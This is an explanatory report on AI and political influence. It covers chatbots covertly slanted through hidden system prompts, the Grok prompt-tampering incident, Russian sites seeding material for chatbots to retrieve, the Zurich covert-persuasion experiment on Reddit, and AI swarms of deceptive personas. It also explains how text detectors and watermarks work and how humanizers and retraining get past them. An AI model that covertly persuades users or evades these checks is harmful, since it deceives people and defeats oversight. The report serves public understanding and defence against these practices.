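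Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that he considers it unethical to use generative AI to talk with voters. He said a disclaimer would make it a lot better but would defeat the original purpose of political texting. Justice has a commercial reason to say this because Peerly competes with the AI firms, but the people in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, who had no such reason, also disapproved.

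A one-sided message becomes part of an influence operation when its sponsor organises a campaign and hides its own role. Acutus and "Trolling Stone" clearly meet this definition, while a text that names its sponsor and discloses its use of AI is advertising. Obsolete cites a WIRED investigation that found a marketing agency, acting on behalf of Build American AI, offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Such a video is covert influence unless viewers know about the payment, in which case it is an advertisement, whether or not anyone used AI to make it.

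The same test separates lobbying from astroturfing. Suppose a gas company opposes a new rule on boilers. If it uses AI to draft a letter to the regulator and signs it with its own name, that is lobbying. If it offers customers an AI tool that helps them write their own letters, that is still lobbying, though the regulator may overestimate how strongly those customers feel. If it sends letters in the names of people who never agreed to them, that is astroturfing, even if every argument is sound.

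Contractors make the test harder to apply, because each organisation can say another was responsible. Taylor's campaign said it couldn't control outside groups, and Leading the Future said its vendor had acted without its knowledge. Both statements may be true, but Plagiarism Today points out that this many layers let whoever pays for a campaign claim ignorance of how it was done.

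## Can whoever controls a chatbot steer its users' opinions?

Whoever controls an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude already has an audience, unlike a campaign that texts voters. But when researchers had a chatbot slip political arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks, its users' opinions barely changed. A slanted answer probably has more influence when users raise the subject themselves, for example by asking how to vote.

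### Ways to slant an answer

A company that wants to slant its own assistant can write a new system prompt in minutes, but staff can leak the prompt and users can sometimes get the model to repeat it. Slanting the assistant through post-training takes longer but leaves no prompt to leak or extract, so outsiders can detect the slant only by studying the assistant's answers.

Post-training also limits what other operators can do with the model. Many businesses build services on a model they didn't make, and can only write its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with models instructed to argue for it or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But one model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time to promote a conspiracy,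 and instructing the others to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting one. Refusals like these hinder a business that rents the model, but not the company that trained it.

A company can also influence answers through its choice of sources. An assistant that searches the web builds its answer from a handful of pages, and a company could favour friendly publishers without adding anything false. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that biases are hard to identify because companies don't disclose how their models choose sources. Changes in a model's answers are also hard to explain. Kulp (2025) describes an MIT project that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily in 2024. The traits that models associated with the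 candidates shifted over time, but such a shift could come from the news, a routine update or a deliberate decision.

In paid placement, an advertiser pays to appear in an assistant's answer. If someone asks which boiler to buy and the assistant recommends the manufacturer that paid the most, that manufacturer has reached a person who is about to choose. Companies and campaigns can also try to get into answers without paying the AI company, by designing web pages that assistants are likely to find and use. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation.

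### Grok and "white genocide"

The best-known case of a slanted system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide", the conspiracy theory that white South Africans are victims of an organised extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

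xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, without authorisation, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

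SpaceDaily reports that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the subject. Chatbots can invent explanations for their own behaviour, so this adds little to xAI's statement. Musk had previously accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide against white people, but that doesn't show who changed the prompt.

One edit changed the answers of Grok, a widely used chatbot. The edit was so crude that users noticed the same day, and xAI reversed it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and monitor the bot around the clock. Outsiders can check published prompts for political instructions, but the prompts wouldn't reveal a slant that came from post-training.

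### Planting material for chatbots to find

Outsiders who want to influence a chatbot's answers have to rely on web pages, which a model may learn from during training or find in a search. The main suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

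A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, disputes this and criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, wording some of them to get past safety filters, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to call it disinformation.

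The study's own test used 13 questions based on the network's claims. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok each question several times from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. In most of those 34, the chatbot treated the claim as false or unverified, but about ten answers presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

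All 34 citations came in answers about ten very specific claims. Answers about three broad claims that the press had widely debunked apparently contained none. The researchers therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever exists.

The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day can invent an obscure story and be the only source on it, and the study acknowledges that people can create data voids deliberately. Its stronger argument is that few users would ask questions narrow enough to bring up such a story. But some of the voters NPR interviewed use chatbots to check viral claims, so a person who sees an invented story on social media might ask a chatbot about it.

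The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a NewsGuard test in which ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The test covers false claims in general, so the increase may have little to do with Russia.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Grok's outburst and the Pravda citations show what chatbots wrote, but not whether anyone believed it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured the effect on users. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For the first four weeks, participants were paid to do tasks such as planning trips with an ordinary version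 of the chatbot, and their trust in it rose slightly.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week they had at least ten conversations.

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
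- 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a bot that argued openly against their view.

The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The researchers chose the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and because it connects naturally with jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, as a possible response to unemployment caused by AI.

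| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion on basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The hidden arguments' effect was barely distinguishable from zero. For the $1,500 payment, the plausible range ran from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. Weekly surveys found no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

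Both models used in the service could persuade people in a separate test with paid survey participants, where a single conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

### Why so little got through

Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the stealth group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Other political subjects would have offered even fewer openings, since the war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

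The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. A real company could use the same features, since it also chooses the suggestions on its home page.

If the hidden arguments affected only the people who saw the subject mentioned, the effect on them was larger than the average:

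effect on those who saw it = average effect ÷ share who saw it = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This is still only about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. In their own, stricter calculation, the researchers counted only people with whom the chatbot actually argued its assigned side, about half of the group, and found an effect of 0.068 SD, or about a fifth.

Low exposure therefore explains the smaller part of the gap. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the effect, but the open conversation would still have been about five times as persuasive. The rest of the gap probably exists because a sentence or two in a chat about something else leaves no room for the many facts and the replies to objections that make models persuasive in open debate.

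Timing also exaggerates the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by then. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for basic income in the last 24 hours, the hidden arguments had an effect of 0.099 SD, though the researchers did not choose that group at random. The open conversation's effect would also have faded. If it had lost half its strength within weeks, as the chatbot's effect nearly did in the college-fees experiment, it would have been about five times the effect of the hidden arguments instead of ten. The team had planned a later survey but cancelled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect.

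### What users noticed

The stealth group noticed something, rating the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, although they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, so ordinary users might notice less.

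Willingness to keep using the service fell by 0.11 standard deviations, about three times the change in opinion. This is a poor trade for a company that depends on subscriptions, but a government that controlled its country's only permitted assistant would have less to lose.

A chatbot that argued harder would probably lose more users. The researchers took 437 messages for which the stealth chatbot had mentioned basic income in its reply, and generated new replies with an instruction to persuade openly. A model trained to predict which replies people like scored the stealth version higher in 67% of cases.

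Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. A company that wanted large effects would have to argue openly, and then regulators could see it and customers could leave. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power models show in studies has not appeared in the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks it may be harder to turn that power into real influence. The lack of visible cases is reasonable evidence about open campaigns but weaker evidence about subtle slants, which can go unnoticed.

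### Could a small effect still matter?

One objection is that the experiment covered only one low-profile issue. But the researchers picked an issue on which opinions should move easily, and they expect smaller effects on polarised ones, so the narrow scope alone doesn't imply a greater risk elsewhere. An operator could instead tilt answers on many subjects towards one party. This would work only if many slight pushes added up, and the experiment gives little sign that they do. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further than that group's.

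The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions. Post-training it for persuasion or biasing its choice of sources might sway users more. To do that, these methods would have to make passing remarks much more convincing or influence users through answers to questions they already ask.

Another objection is that small effects add up across many users, since 1% of a billion users is 10 million people. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, half of whom use the same assistant. If 1% of those users switched from one candidate to the other, that would move 50,000 votes, enough to reverse a result decided by less than one percentage point. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

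For this to happen, the one-point shift would have to be real, since the estimate is compatible with no effect. It would also have to apply to votes for a candidate, which are usually harder to change than opinions on basic income. People would need to use the assistant about as much as participants who were paid for ten conversations a week, and rival assistants would have to stay neutral or push users in the same direction.

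### When the user is already on the subject

In July 2026, before the main trial, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on the same service to test the effect of a hidden slant. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, rather than waiting for the subject to come up. Some participants got a version with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and to steer web searches towards supporting evidence. Others got a balanced version.

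The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine. Eight weeks later, though, people who had used the slanted version were still less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful, so a false impression of what experts believe may outlast the opinion it was meant to support.

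This result suggests the eight-week trial understates the risk on subjects that users raise and discuss at length. The result would apply to everyday use only if people started such discussions without being paid.

Writing assistants can influence users' opinions on a subject the users have already chosen. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

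*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar results from two experiments with 2,582 people who received biased autocomplete suggestions. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People may adopt an opinion partly because they have just written it down. But the researchers asked participants to write about political issues, which would rarely come up when an assistant completes routine emails.

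### Chatbots as voting advisers

The main obstacle in the eight-week trial doesn't arise when people ask a chatbot how to vote, because they raise the subject themselves and want an answer. NPR reports that in September 2026, Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through the midterm ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but it compared the candidates on criteria he chose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who sent Claude a photo of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but it linked to voter guides when she asked for progressive groups' recommendations instead.

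People rarely ask chatbots how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

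On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. In a poll reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 planned to get information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65.

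An operator who controlled the assistant would have the best chance to sway voters in small contests just before the vote. Few voters know much about a candidate for judge, for example, so they have little to check the answer against, and the effect has no time to fade. The eight-week trial didn't test a slanted chatbot on people who wanted its advice, which seems to be the strongest objection to it.

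Whoever controls a chatbot would still need people to act on what they read, and there is little evidence that they do. Macdonald (2026) reports that a voting-advice chatbot had large effects on political knowledge in three experiments with nearly 2,900 young voters who supported no party, but knowing more about the parties is different from voting as a chatbot suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human, yet donations were the same in all three groups.

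Sycophancy could also hinder an operator who wants to change users' opinions. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser", and Batista warned that it may select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings. An operator could try to train the assistant to be less sycophantic, but that might make it less popular.

Voters would struggle to recognise a deliberate slant, because chatbots already make so many mistakes about elections. A voter who noticed a false statement would have little reason to suspect it was intentional. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

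## How hard is it to tell that a message or account is run by AI?

People who read a reply on Reddit or get a message from a stranger often don't know whether AI wrote it, and in most recent tests people did little better than guessing. Software does much better on long, unedited text, but it misses many messages that an operator has shortened, restyled or run through a rewriting tool. Investigators often learn more from how accounts behave together than from the text, but a private conversation gives them little behaviour to study.

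### What people can tell

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the results of 1,023 such games, each lasting up to five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular sort of young person, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human in 73% of games. Without the invented character, they chose it in 36%. Any operator can add such a character with a few lines of instruction.

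Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their partners was a machine, but people on social media usually have no such warning. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into groups of three to work on tasks such as creative writing, without telling them that some teammates were AI. Afterwards, participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human ones as AI. People who knew more about AI were no better at telling them apart.

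The AI teammates did write differently from the humans, with fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. Software trained on such features picked out the AI in 95% of the groups that had one, where guessing would have succeeded in a third. Participants relied instead on whether a teammate seemed fast, fluent or scripted, which had little to do with who was human. The software had learned from other conversations with the same AI agents, an advantage that investigators of a new operation lack.

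People do somewhat better in other tests. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. They were right in 68% of games, but in only 60% of those against a bot. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed real Reddit discussions next to AI-written ones to 203 people, who identified the real one 61% of the time. These tests used older models, so current ones may be harder to spot.

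Experience with AI seems to help people recognize longer AI-written texts. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI-written articles accurately. Brief training helps much less. It raised accuracy to only about 55% in earlier research reviewed in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Familiarity with AI gave no consistent advantage in the experiments by Yan and colleagues and by Jones and Bergen, perhaps because a few lines of chat contain far fewer clues than an article.

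Readers also lose attention as they judge more items. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, readers improved over the first 15 to 20 items, but after about 30 they got worse and increasingly called everything fake. Someone scrolling through a social media feed passes 30 items in minutes.

### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known test outside a laboratory was run on Reddit users without their consent. On the forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that passed as ordinary users. Some accounts claimed to belong to people whose experience gave their arguments weight, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black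 man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the forum's moderators in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators told users in April. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments had earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, and that no user had raised concerns that AI wrote them. The forum's rules forbid users to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith, so the lack of complaints is weaker evidence that users were fooled than it seems. Reddit said it had detected many of the fake accounts, evidently using information that readers lacked.

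The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, and invented traumatic histories to win arguments. They also complained that the researchers had started personalising the comments without going back to the university's ethics committee. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the question was important enough to justify secrecy because warning people would have ruined the test.

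Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The delta figures therefore never went through review, and they compare the AI with whoever commented rather than with people who were trying equally hard to persuade.

### How text detectors work

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and mostly picks likely ones. Some detectors exploit this. They have a model read the text and measure how surprising it finds each word on average:

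average surprise = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, and n is the number of words. The word "Paris" adds almost no surprise after "The capital of France is". AI text tends to have a lower average surprise than human text, because people choose less predictable words.

But some people also write predictably, especially in a language they are still learning. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. Of these, 89 were flagged as AI by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven. Detectors have improved since then, but an operator could still evade a test for predictability by asking the AI for less predictable wording.

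Trained classifiers, such as the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero, learn to distinguish AI text from human text using large numbers of examples of both. This lets them pick up patterns nobody has described. Their weakness is that they learn how the particular models in their training data write.

An operator can change those habits cheaply. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained four models further on up to 2,000 real tweets, for between 3 cents and $26 per model. Before this training, the models wrote tweets that were too long and full of emojis, and a classifier trained on their output was up to 99% accurate. Accuracy dropped significantly on tweets from the retrained models, and further still when the detector had no access to the model. Human readers judged tweets from a retrained GPT-4o correctly 54% of the time.

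A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's developer deliberately adds to the model's text. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key and the previous word determine which words in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red" before the model writes each new word. The model then chooses green words more often. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check for it by counting the green words.

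Suppose a watermark makes a model favor "green" words, and half of all words are green at any point in the text. A 200-word text without a watermark will contain about 100 green words, and the chance that it contains 140 or more is less than one in ten million. The same proportion in a 20-word post is 14 green words, and about 6% of posts without a watermark contain at least that many by chance. A watermark strong enough to identify an AI-written essay may therefore be too weak to identify an AI-written tweet.

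Rewriting also weakens a watermark, because it changes the neighbouring words that determine which words count as green. Translation replaces every word. The method also needs the developer's cooperation, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

Translation is also a problem for the other detectors. If an immigrant writes a post in Spanish and has ChatGPT translate it into English, the wording is the model's but the opinion is entirely the immigrant's. A detector that flags the post is right about the wording, but the flag misleads an investigator who wants to know whether the opinion is a person's. A detector could flag propaganda that a human writes and a model translates for the same reason.

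### Error rates in recent tests

Detectors can wrongly label human-made items as AI-made (false positives) or miss AI-made items (false negatives). On long, unedited text, the best commercial products now make few mistakes of either kind.

The research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, plain AI writing, and AI writing that imitated a particular author. The Decoder reports that no detector missed more than 0.7% of the plain AI text. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). Detection rates fell sharply when AI imitated an author's style.

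BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of a University of Chicago study by Jabarian and Imas, reports near-zero error rates for the detector Pangram, but says open-source tools labelled up to 78% of human text as AI. Text length also affects accuracy. GPTZero and Originality.ai both struggled with very short samples, which Chicago Booth defines as passages under 50 words. Many social media posts are shorter than that.

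Editing causes much larger errors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash rework 642 summaries of academic papers, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original summaries from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them. The ranges below cover the two periods the papers came from.

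| Text | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Summary that AI wrote from the full paper | 2.6–2.7% | 14.9–15.7% |
| Human summary that AI reworded | 19.9–35.6% | 51.5–62.4% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 96.6–98.5% | 96.0–96.1% |

Karr and colleagues tested only one humanizer, and they used academic summaries rather than political comments. Still, a single automated step may let an operator get almost all of their AI-written text past a detector that would otherwise catch nearly all of it. Some operators also remove the punctuation that readers associate with chatbots, which takes even less effort.

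Good detectors can disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles and found that they agreed on 88%. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labeled the article as AI and GPTZero labeled it as human.

Nobody can measure how much AI-written text goes undetected in real use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could check false positives on university applications from before ChatGPT, but there was no way to know which later applicants had used AI. Investigators have the same problem with influence operations, because they know only about the ones they found.

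### Why half the alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a platform checks one million messages, of which 1% come from an influence operation that uses AI. The detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 messages from the operation and 9,900 other messages, so just over half of its flags would be wrong.

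- The operation sent 10,000 messages, and the detector flags 9,500 of them.
- Other people wrote 990,000 messages, and the detector flags 9,900 of those.

share of alarms that are right = 9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 9,900) ≈ 49%

If the platform deleted everything the detector flagged, it would remove more legitimate messages than messages from the operation. Catching all 10,000 of the operation's messages would raise its share of the flagged messages only to 50%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 91%. For this kind of search, a low false positive rate matters much more than a high catch rate.

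It is hard to show that a detector is that good. A detector that flags none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages as AI could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, only 62% of the alarms in the example would be right.

The example also assumes that nobody outside the operation uses AI. If people had used a chatbot to help write one in ten of the other messages, and the detector caught 95% of those too, it would flag about 103,000 innocent messages. Only one flag in twelve would point to the operation. A better detector couldn't solve this problem, because most of the innocent messages it flagged would in fact have been written with AI.

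A platform can do better by judging accounts instead of single messages. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human messages, and the platform acts only when at least three of an account's 20 messages are flagged, it would wrongly act against only about one human account in 1,000. This assumes the detector's mistakes are random, and the non-native speakers' essays suggest they may not be. A person whose normal style looks like AI would be flagged repeatedly.

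### Looking for coordination

Investigators can also ignore the writing and look for signs that the same operator runs several accounts. The accounts may share an internet address, a device or a payment card. They may post within seconds of each other, or during the office hours of a country other than the one they claim to be in, as the supposed Hong Kong consultants who used ChatGPT did. They may also repeatedly share the same links and like one another's posts.

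A single coincidence means little, but several together can be strong evidence that two accounts are linked. Suppose one user in 100 shares a given article. Two unrelated users will both share it in one pair out of 10,000, and both will share the same three unrelated articles in one pair out of a trillion. But real users aren't fully independent. Supporters of the same party may share the same three articles within an hour because they all read the same newsletter, so investigators have to distinguish fake accounts from real people who are organised.

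This method is better suited to detecting influence operations than text detection is, because it finds hidden coordination whether people or machines do the writing. It also doesn't flag ordinary users who polish their posts with AI. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a paper from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, recommends prioritising coordination over the content of individual posts.

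However, only the platforms hold the login and device records. Outside researchers have to work from public activity, and they can see less of it than before. A researcher who studies AI-run accounts wrote in Stuff (2026) that academics no longer have access to the platform data needed to detect such manipulation.

### AI swarms

Coordination is easiest to see when one operator runs many accounts in the same way. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could remove this sign of coordination. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can plan and act by themselves) that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

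In the small-town dispute over a shopping centre, an operator using the old method would have forty fake residents post the same few paragraphs. In a swarm, "Margaret" the retired nurse might chat about her garden for months before mentioning the plan, and another fake resident might oppose it at first. Each would have its own vocabulary, friends and posting hours, so a detector that looks for similar accounts would find little. Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus, in which people mistake one operator's view for the independent opinion of many neighbours.

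All forty agents would still have to favour the shopping centre in the end. Schroeder and colleagues suggest monitoring for groups of accounts whose opinions drift in the same direction, though they expect operators to respond by imitating the patterns of real grassroots movements. Agents that run on the same model may also share habits of style. Yan and colleagues gave some of their agents a supportive manner and others a contrarian one, and the software recognised both.

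There are good reasons to doubt that such swarms are an immediate threat. UBC, the university of one of the article's authors, describes full-scale swarms as still theoretical in its announcement *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026). *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from human campaigns that use AI, and predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come first. People planned and ran the operations that AI companies have exposed, which fits that prediction.

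It is also doubtful whether swarms would change many minds in the real world, a doubt Simon and Tadepalli raise about AI persuasion in general. Schroeder and colleagues themselves note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame this partly on the limits of human staff. But adding many more accounts wouldn't help if those accounts also mostly reached the same few people.

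A swarm might avoid that problem by joining communities instead of broadcasting to them, as the Zurich accounts did on a small scale. Nobody has shown that this would work with thousands of personas over several months. A swarm that worked as described would be hard to find, so the lack of known cases is only modest evidence against the threat.

### Private conversations

Nearly all of these methods fail in a private conversation. There are no other accounts to compare, and no bystanders who might recognise an invented biography. The messages are often short, and apps such as WhatsApp encrypt them so that even the company can't read them. Filters with access to the text can still miss the danger, as they did with the romance-baiting dialogues.

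The recipient of a message may have no reason to suspect that it came from AI. In a game about spotting machines, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Few of them did, even though they were looking for machines, and people rarely treat a new friend that way.

Knowing the supposed sender may not help much either. Wellyanto and colleagues built an AI system to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the real person and the imitation together, and seven mistook the imitation for the real person. Twenty rounds are too few to show whether the participants were guessing or had a modest ability to tell the two apart. An operator might attempt a similar imitation with a stolen message archive.

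The company that provides the model may be best placed to detect AI-run accounts, because it sees the operator's instructions as well as the finished messages. In one of OpenAI's February 2026 cases, scammers posing as lawyers who could recover stolen money mostly used ChatGPT to translate their private messages to and from victims, so OpenAI could read exchanges that took place on other companies' apps. In a few cases, users asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". The "Date Bait" scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end.

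A messaging platform can't see these instructions, but it knows which accounts exist, whom they contact and whether anyone replies. The model provider usually has to infer this from what operators paste into the chat, and OpenAI couldn't verify how many people the scammers had defrauded or how much they had taken. If an operator runs an open-weight model privately and writes to targets through an encrypted app, the platform has little more than contact records and the model's developer has nothing.

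## Can AI-made voices, videos and news broadcasts be detected?

Synthetic voices and videos are about as hard to recognise as AI-written messages. In the larger recent tests, people correctly distinguished them from real recordings about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection software is very accurate on the datasets researchers build for it, but much less accurate on files from the internet. Some companies mark what their models make, but an operator can avoid the mark by using another model, and social media platforms often remove it.

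### Cloned voices, fake presenters and borrowed faces

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered recording in which a real person appears to say or do something they never did. In January 2024, an automated call in President Biden's voice told Democratic voters, estimated to number in the tens of thousands, not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a political consultant was behind the call. A magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offers voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. In October 2026, the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices before the midterms (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

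AI-made presenters can be invented or can use the faces of people viewers already know. Between October 2025 and June 2026, a network of 30 TikTok accounts posted more than 550 videos, nearly all with polished female presenters reading the news. A Channel NewsAsia investigation found that AI had made 98% of the presenters and that nearly nine in ten videos contained false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, according to The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026). The videos opened with a real event and then added the false material. A McGill University study found at least 293 accounts spreading divisive political deepfakes, some with the faces of Canadian influencers, according to Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*.

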